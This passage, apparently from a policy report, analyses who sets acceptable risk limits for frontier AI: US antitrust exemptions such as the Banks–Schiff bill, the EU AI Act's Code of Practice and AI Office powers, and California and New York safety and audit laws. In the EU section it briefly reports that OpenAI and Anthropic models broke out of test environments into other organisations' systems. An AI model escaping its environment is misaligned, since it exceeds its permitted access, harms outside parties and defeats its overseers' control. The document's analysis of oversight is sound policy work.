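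Amodei seems largely to agree. He wrote in September that society must have a say in how AI is used. In his second essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line Mowshowitz quotes with approval. His first essay left open how much of the limit developers would negotiate among themselves and how much a government would decide. If officials only gave permission for the talks, the companies would still set the limit.

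## Antitrust exemptions for safety: bills, guidance and objections

Congress can exempt specified cooperation among AI developers from antitrust law. Enforcement agencies can only say what cooperation they are unlikely to challenge, so customers and states could still sue. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as asking for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A joint slowdown goes well beyond conversation, so it would need stronger protection.

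### What existing law offers

Three federal statutes already protect some cooperation between competitors. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, dates from 1984 and covers joint research, testing and standard-setting, which courts must judge under the rule of reason. If the companies have notified the government, a plaintiff who wins can recover only its actual losses, not triple damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. He suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered flaw, through a temporary and transparent process.

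Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives stronger protection under closer supervision. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement initiated by the president for national defence. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the attorney general must first consult the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and then find that the agreement is necessary and that no less restrictive option would work. The government normally publishes the agreement and holds the meetings in public, and the attorney general reports on it to Congress every year. Each agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. President Trump has used section 708 in his second term for munitions and nuclear energy. An agreement on dangerous AI might also qualify, but the president would have to start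 it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about computer threats and help one another defend against them. Congress set it to expire in September 2025 but has since extended it to 11 December 2026. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

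A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither binds private plaintiffs or states. The process often takes months, but in spring 2020 the department took only about a week to clear a plan by medical suppliers to cooperate on protective equipment.

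Finally, the agencies can issue a general policy statement. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Their statement covered technical details such as the signature of an attack, and according to Mondaq, the same approach may not settle questions about release dates or the pace of development. The agencies also had broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. Under those guidelines, the agencies had promised not to challenge most collaborations with up to 20% of a market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The leading AI developers together would probably have exceeded that share. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but do not appear to have issued one.

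| Tool | What it could cover | Whom it protects against | Who supervises | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and production act | Joint research, tests and standards, but not limits on output | Nobody fully; it softens the legal test and the damages | Agencies receive notice | In force, no end date |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Agreements the president initiates for national defence | Federal and state enforcers, private plaintiffs | The attorney general approves and reports | In force, no known use for frontier AI |
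| 2015 cybersecurity act | Threat information and help with defences | Federal and state enforcers, private plaintiffs | Nobody in advance | In force through 11 December |
| Business review letter | One plan, as the companies describe it | The Justice Department, which can change its mind | The Justice Department | Available |
| Policy statement | Kinds of conduct the agencies describe | The agencies that issue it | The same agencies | One for cybersecurity, none for AI |
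| Banks–Schiff bill | Information about AI dangers, and joint delays | Federal and state enforcers, private plaintiffs | The Justice Department receives notice of delays | Not law |

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a new exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). House members from both parties introduced a companion bill the same day. It covers six risks:

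- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, copying or weaponizing AI in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- AI giving substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure, with significant effects on security or public health;
- people losing much of their ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system;
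- AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- unauthorized access to AI that creates such a risk or serves one of the four countries.

The exemption would let companies exchange information and assistance, including staff, data and software. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI, as long as they first gave written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. They would not need the department's approval.

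In both cases the companies' "exclusive purpose" must be to reduce one of the six risks, and no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they do may serve another purpose. A company that receives information must have internal controls to keep it from using the information for anything else. In a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove they met the good-faith and purpose requirements.

Suppose two developers find that their unreleased models can both help design a dangerous virus. They agree to hold the models back for three months and notify the department the day before the delay begins. A customer who loses money because of the delay sues. Under present law, the developers might owe three times the customer's loss. Under the bill, they would owe nothing if they proved that they had acted only to reduce the danger. If an email showed that one company's finance chief also wanted to keep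 charging for an older model, the court would have to decide whether that motive was more than insubstantial. Because the test is about purpose, a delay could qualify even if it raised the companies' profits.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop the delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if he showed that the delay would probably increase the six risks overall, for example by letting a Chinese developer take the lead. But if the delay qualified for the exemption and did not increase those risks, he could not stop it on the ground that it harmed patients or customers too much.

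Some of the bill's safeguards are weaker than its sponsors suggested. Senator Jim Banks's office said in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts. In the bill's text, those exclusions apply only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to delay. Price-fixing would still fail the purpose test, but developers that jointly refused to work with a company that would not slow down could more plausibly call their refusal a safety measure.

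Banks presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and did not mention joint delays, but Senator Adam Schiff's office mentioned them in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The bill's wording is broad enough to allow even a cap on the growth of capabilities, if the companies could tie it to one of the six risks.

The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to pursue one. The public might never learn that competitors had agreed to delay a model. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and no expiry date for the exemption.

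### Whether the exemption is in the defence bill

Schiff and Banks also tried to use the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 13 July they filed an amendment to the Senate version, probably to add the exemption (Congressional Record, 13 July). The next day the Senate failed to open debate on the bill for unrelated reasons. The House passed its version on 22 July, a day before the separate exemption bill appeared (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

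*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress had still not agreed on a final defence bill on 1 December. The exemption was therefore not law, and nobody had publicly confirmed that it would be in the final text. If negotiators leave it out, the separate bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

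### The case for a statute

Schnabel and Crane make the fullest argument for the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security. They had developed a similar proposal at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral.

Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Chinese developers have used deceptive methods to distill American models, and often publish the copies for anyone to download. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months but now trail by four to six, partly because of distillation. Each American company sees only some of the suspicious accounts and questions, so together they could detect more. But Meserole said antitrust concerns had made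 the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

Schnabel and Crane also see a need for joint delays. A company can slow distillation by first releasing a new model only to trusted customers, but that achieves little if a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone, because Chinese developers can distill that model instead. Several companies might also be willing to give the government 90 days to test their models before release, rather than the 30 days in a recent executive order, but none wants to wait alone. An agreement would solve the problem, but it could look like an illegal restriction on output.

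Schnabel and Crane consider guidance useful but insufficient, because it cannot stop private or state lawsuits. They cite cybersecurity as a precedent, where companies remained uncertain after the 2014 policy statement and Congress passed the cybersecurity act 20 months later. They also argue that small developers would benefit from a clear statute, since these companies have fewer lawyers and do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

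The 2015 act is a better precedent for the first half of the bill than for the second. It protects exchanges of information and assistance but does not let companies agree to hold back their products. The evidence that antitrust law is the main obstacle to cooperation comes largely from the companies and their lawyers. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

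### Objections from enforcers and a competitor

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded to Amodei's request in September by saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that large AI companies might use safety rules to keep out challengers while an exemption let them stop competing with each other. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He is open to some legal reassurance, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024 and helped start work on new ones.

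Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to talks. He said on 17 September that officials were considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI, and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Nobody had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This made the companies' complaints about legal uncertainty less convincing, because they could easily have asked for one. But by 7 October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

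Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

Kanter is right that a company can test and delay its own model, but in the earlier two-company example, slowing down without an agreement cost each developer $2bn. As Khan suggests, product liability law gives companies a reason to be careful, but it mostly applies after someone has been hurt.

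OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, weakened the case for an exemption when he said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that the three did not need an exemption to talk. That may be true of talks about threats, but it does not show that they could lawfully agree to develop AI more slowly.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that the rules for such an important technology could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own reasons to oppose them. But his concern is partly justified, because the bill would protect developers of any size without requiring the largest ones to let smaller ones join.

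### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). In this informal poll, the Chamber chose the experts, quoted them anonymously and gave no count of their answers.

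One expert's reason was the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation before release to any agreement among developers. A third worried that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change or withdraw guidance.

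The last argument raises a problem for companies, because a developer can't rely on guidance for a two-year slowdown if agencies can easily withdraw it. The same expert also noted that the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid agencies and courts to weigh safety against lost competition. If so, a policy statement could not make a joint slowdown lawful. The agencies could only promise not to sue over one, and customers could still sue and cite the decision.

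### Regulatory capture

Ferguson's suspicion resembles the economist George Stigler's argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Companies can gain from rules that keep out new competitors or weaken substitutes, and they offer politicians votes and money in return. The public often loses but has little reason to organize, because the loss is spread over so many people.

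Suppose three developers could each earn an extra $1bn by agreeing to improve their models slowly, at a cost of $30 to each of 100 million customers. Each developer would spend millions on lobbying for permission, while hardly any customer would spend a day opposing it to save $30.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where more farmers used trucks, and lower ones where railroads carried freight over short distances and so faced more competition from trucks. Officials could justify the limits as protection for roads, sometimes rightly, but the strength of the interested groups helped to explain how strict the limits were.

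A developer that sincerely feared a disaster would ask for much the same things as one that wanted to keep out rivals, so wanting regulation does not prove that a company is trying to capture it. Google's endorsement of the Banks–Schiff bill is compatible with both motives. Better evidence of capture would be agreements that began whenever a smaller company was about to catch up, or that ended when the leaders' own models were ready. Capture would also be more likely if the companies saved money on research during a slowdown without spending more on safety, or lobbied for the exemption while opposing outside supervision of it.

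Some evidence in this case goes against the theory. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks without an exemption and lost part of its lead as a result. The leading developers also disagreed in September about whether they needed a waiver. But none of them has yet operated under an exemption, which would provide stronger evidence.

A regulator with power over AI could also be captured, because it would attract the same lobbying. Critics accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a public body, of being too close to the nuclear industry. Supervision makes capture harder only if outsiders can see what the regulator does.

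### Whether an exemption would give companies public authority

An exemption only removes a prohibition. Developers who signed an agreement could not order another company to stop, and the Banks–Schiff bill would not let anyone release a model that another law forbade. By contrast, the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade associations write codes that bound whole industries once the president approved them. The Supreme Court struck that system down in 1935.

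In practice the difference may be small. If the companies that sign make nearly all of the most capable models, their agreement determines what everyone else can use and affects how much danger everyone faces. A public body would normally have to explain such a decision and face challenges to it.

American law limits how far states can hand this sort of power to private competitors. Practising dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board, which told people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state did not actively supervise it. A supervisor must actually review the substance of a decision and be able to veto or change it. The Banks–Schiff bill would fail that standard, since a delay could go ahead even if nobody at the Justice Department read the notice, but Congress is free to grant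 a federal exemption on easier terms.

Active supervision would do the most to change who decides how much risk is acceptable. If a public agency had to approve each delay, the companies would propose a limit and the agency would decide. Antitrust lawyers are poorly qualified to judge whether a model could help make a virus, so they would need advice from a technical agency. In an emergency, companies could start a delay immediately and end it if the agency refused approval within, say, 14 days. Even a strong approval rule can become a formality. No attorney general is reported to have rejected an agreement under the Defense Production Act, although this may be because officials fix problems during drafting.

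Open membership would answer part of Gomez's objection. Any developer that met the same security requirements could join, see the evidence and argue against a threshold that favoured the leading developers. Competitors would then have a fairer say in the decision, but the public would not. Open membership could also make the agreement harder to check, since it would leave fewer outsiders like those in the smog case.

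To help with that problem, the government could announce which companies had agreed to a delay, what kind of danger they feared and how long they would wait, while keeping the technical details secret. Researchers could then compare the timing with the companies' product plans. But the bill would bar the Justice Department from releasing even the notice.

If each delay had an end date, companies would have to justify extending it, using what they had learned in the meantime. The exemption itself could also expire, so that Congress would have to review how companies had used it. But an expiring law can leave companies unsure whether they can rely on it. The 2015 cybersecurity act came up for renewal repeatedly, and in November 2026, 35 business associations were still asking Congress for a longer extension for this reason. Congress could avoid most of that uncertainty by giving the statute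 a long life and limiting each delay to a short period.

An exemption with all four conditions would work much like regulation in which companies make the first proposal, except that participation would be voluntary. Developers could lawfully sign a contract that penalized racing, but a developer that refused to sign could keep racing while the others waited.

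## The European Union: developers propose the limit and the Commission reviews it

The European Union's AI Act requires any developer that offers one of the most capable AI models in the EU to assess and reduce the model's dangers, whatever its competitors do. But the Act does not state how much risk is acceptable. Under a code of practice that most leading Western developers have signed, each company proposes its own limit and explains it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

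### What the AI Act leaves open

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a danger that could spread widely through society. The danger must come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion). That threshold covered every frontier model in mid-2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

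Developers of these models have four extra duties, summarized in Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. None of these duties includes a figure like the nuclear regulators' 1 in 10,000. A developer could halve a risk and still leave it far too high, and no one could tell from the Act's wording whether it had done enough.

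### How a developer sets its own limit

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how developers should fill that gap. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits each signatory to adopting a safety framework that contains "systemic risk acceptance criteria". Every framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattack; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

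For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. The developer must then justify why its tiers keep each risk and the total risk acceptable.

The developer must also apply its criteria with a safety margin. The margin allows for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, improvements made after the test, and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

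If the risk is not acceptable by these criteria, the developer may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has fixed the problem and repeated the assessment. As written, this rule covers training and internal use. It was unclear whether the conditions that attorneys general placed on OpenAI did too.

A developer sends the AI Office its complete framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may at first send only its reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risks, then deliver the test results up to 15 business days later. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

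### Cyberattack, from criterion to decision

Suppose a developer tests its models on a simulated company network. A model is in tier 1 if it takes over the network in fewer than 20% of attempts, and in tier 2 if it succeeds more often. Tier 3 is for models that can break into well-protected critical systems without human help. The developer will release a tier 1 model to everyone, a tier 2 model only with strong safeguards, and a tier 3 model to nobody. Because its tests may miss some abilities, the developer adds a safety margin by lowering the tier 2 threshold from 20% to 10%.

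A new model succeeds in 14% of attempts, so it falls in tier 2. The developer works out how criminals might use the model and estimates how likely and how harmful such attacks would be. Under the Code, these estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate". The developer adds filters that block requests for help with attacks, and asks outside experts to get around them. If the experts succeed too often, the developer must withhold the model or restrict who can use it. It must also improve the filters and assess the risk again. If the filters work well enough, the developer can release the model. Its report to the AI Office must include the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's work from each relevant test.

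Suppose a second developer starts tier 2 at 40%, or 30% with its margin. The same model would fall in tier 1, and the second developer could release it to everyone without the extra filters. Both companies would have followed the procedure. The Code requires "appropriate" tiers, so the AI Office would have to argue that 40% was too high.

The Code requires a risk tier above the one a model has reached, but Astra has reached Critical, the highest cyber threshold OpenAI has published. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Either company may have given the AI Office a separate document that supplies what is missing, but outsiders cannot easily check, because signatories have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only as far as that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

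In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared companies' frameworks with the Code's rules on acceptance criteria. Most thresholds were written in words rather than numbers, and OpenAI had not explained how it chose its own. Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". xAI gave numbers, for example that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. But it did not connect this figure to any specific way someone might cause harm, so readers could not tell why 1 in 20 was safe enough and 1 in 10 was not.

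### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code. Three chairs, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and six vice-chairs spent nine months on the safety chapter, revising it over several rounds of comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission counted more than 1,000 participants in drafting the whole Code. Participants could respond to a survey and attend working groups, and developers also had separate workshops, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. People outside the industry therefore had some say in how companies must set their limits, but not in what those limits are.

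OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the one on copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code have the same duties under the Act but must show by other means that they meet them. The Commission has suggested that they compare their own measures with the Code's, and has warned that they may receive more questions than signatories. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed or to comply with the Code's chapters "another way". The Code has therefore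 become the standard even for companies that rejected it. Even signatories are not protected, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of obeying the Act.

### The powers in force since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can:

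- require a developer to hand over documents and other information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code;
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8bn. At that rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2bn, roughly the penalty that would have persuaded a developer to slow down in the earlier two-company example. But the Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, so for a fast-growing company it is much less than 3% of current revenue. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

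### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety. About 20 received questions about copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release.

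By 11 September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. That day, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The two companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

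On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

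The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined any developer under these rules, and it is not publicly known to have restricted or evaluated a model under its new powers.

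### Whether the AI Office can overrule a developer

The AI Office can overrule a developer's decision that a model is safe enough. If its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, it can order the developer to reduce that risk, even if the model meets every criterion in the developer's framework. It can also have the model taken off the market. The developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts.

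An AI developer can release a model and leave the AI Office to show that something is wrong, whereas a nuclear operator cannot run a reactor until the regulator is satisfied. Having to prove its case puts the AI Office at a disadvantage when nobody can measure the risk well. Virkkunen said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Yet OpenAI released Astra after rating it Critical, and the Commission has not publicly challenged that decision.

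The AI Office's authority is weakest before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that the summer's incidents fall outside the Act. A Commission official agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On this reading, the AI Office could punish a developer after a dangerous test went wrong but could not stop the test beforehand. The Code's signatories have promised to stop developing a model if its risk is unacceptable, but it is uncertain whether the AI Office could enforce that promise before release.

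### Whether it has the staff and access to judge

When the Code appeared in July 2025, its chairs and vice-chairs warned that the AI Office was too small. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they called for 100 people in the unit responsible for AI safety and 200 to implement the whole Act. They praised the existing staff but said that constant deadlines left nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They urged the Commission to follow the example of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by recruiting quickly and paying well above normal government salaries.

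The chairs had also written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They cited estimates that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, which would leave the staff less time for each model unless the Commission raised the threshold.

The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models. The Office also sent developers guidance on how outsiders should test their models, which gives it some influence over the evidence it will later judge. But Virkkunen acknowledged that the most advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that evaluating them takes rare talent and enough time.

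The AI Office has better access than most outsiders. Developers must send it their full reports on each model, except anything national security law requires them to remove, and it can ask for more samples of test results. Signatories must usually also give independent evaluators free access to a model on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally cannot block those evaluators from publishing for more than 30 business days, a stronger guarantee than some of Anthropic's own evaluators have.

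Even so, most of the evidence comes from the developer, which designs the tests and writes the report. For example, a signatory must report a serious cyber breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, but that rule does not help if the company has not noticed.

### Self-regulation under public inspection

This arrangement is arguably still self-regulation, with officials reviewing the companies' documents. As in Norway's offshore oil industry, the companies that profit from the activity write the criteria. The Code may also reward vagueness, because the AI Office can more easily show that a developer broke a promise to stop at a 20% success rate than a promise to stop at "significant" ability, since the developer can dispute what "significant" means.

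Inspection changes companies' incentives somewhat, because the AI Office can compare every signatory's criteria and ask why one company accepts a risk that another doesn't. The Code also requires frameworks to match the state of the art, so a company with unusually loose criteria would have to defend them. But if all the leading developers were too lax, comparing their criteria would not reveal it.

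Defenders of the Code can reply that a regulator without reliable estimates should not set a number yet. The number might soon be out of date, and a court might strike it down if officials could not justify it. Koessler and colleagues also advise against relying on risk thresholds for now.

This is a good argument against writing a precise probability of disaster into law, but a weaker one for letting developers choose the limit, because they lack reliable estimates too and profit if it is loose. The NRC published its safety goals even though the available estimates were poor.

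A regulator could also set minimum standards without choosing a single number for everything. Anterola and colleagues propose common floors with a shared method of measurement, which companies could exceed but not undercut. They think a common floor is feasible for cyberattacks at roughly the level of OpenAI's High threshold, because Google DeepMind's threshold describes about the same harm. They also propose a floor for AI that speeds up AI research, based on how fast progress departs from its past trend. They found no basis yet for a common cyber floor at OpenAI's Critical level, so developers would still apply their own criteria there, as they would for biological weapons.

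The Commission has mixed interests of its own. Virkkunen has called faster development of European models the most important task, so the Commission polices AI developers while also wanting some of them to succeed. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so recalling an American model could harm trade or diplomatic relations. Still, the Commission answers to an elected parliament and 27 governments, which gives about 450 million people more influence over it than they have over any developer's board. The Code's chairs recommended reviewing the safety chapter about every two years. A review in 2027 could add minimum requirements for all developers where the evidence supports them.

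## The United States: state audits, a voluntary accord and bills to block models

No American regulator can take a frontier model off the market because it is too dangerous, as the European Commission can. Three states have passed laws about the most capable models, the White House has a voluntary accord with six companies, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would go further. These measures differ in who sets the limit on risk and who, if anyone, can stop a model that exceeds it.

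### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls it a pared-back successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard was vague, but the legislature would have written it and the state could have enforced it in court.

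SB 53 lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Its strictest duties apply to developers that earn more than $500m a year and train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers must be more open about how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn in damage, for example through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. Developers must plan for these disasters, but each decides what probability of one is acceptable.

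SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal duties but gives nobody the power to block a release. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The maximum is $1m per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

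New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

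Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, went further by requiring developers to have their work audited by an outside party every year, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### What an auditor could object to

In September 2026, California became the first state to regulate who may audit AI companies, though it does not require audits. Newsom signed two laws that month. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from auditing an AI company's compliance with state law. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organization, which must show the state that it can assess the risks of AI models.

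AB 1405 also requires an audit report to include the results, any remedies for the problems found, the audit's limitations, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to release a model only if the model's filters block at least 95% of 1,000 test requests for help with a dangerous virus. An auditor finds that the developer released its latest model even though the filters blocked only 91%. The auditor can report that the developer broke its own rule. It could also object if the developer had run only 50 requests or had no record of who approved the release.

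Now suppose the filters blocked 96%. The company has kept its promise, but the auditor thinks the promise is too weak. If each request has a 4% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 25 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor could mention this as a limitation of the test, but could not report a violation. It also could not object if the company lowered the requirement to 90% next month and published its reasons. The auditor could not order the company to withdraw the model in any of these cases.

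Audits might eventually test companies against standards other than their own. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups to identify standards, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But the law does not require any developer to meet those standards or hire an auditor, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The auditors will also depend on the companies for money and access. SB 813 lets them accept market-rate payment from the developer they examine, as long as it does not depend on the result. AB 1405 bars people from auditing work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Even an evaluator that takes no fee may need the company's help. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article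 posted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

Newsom has suggested that the state may want more power. Nine days after signing the two laws, he ordered officials to speed up their introduction. He also asked for advice by 16 November on placing verification organizations inside frontier developers and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. A kill switch would address the second weakness in the example, the auditor's inability to stop a model, but the state would still need a rule for when to use it.

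### One framework for the law and another for the company

A company that knows the state will enforce its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Mowshowitz claims Anthropic has already done this. It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. He describes the compliance framework as a submission for the law and the scaling policy as the one the company uses "for real".

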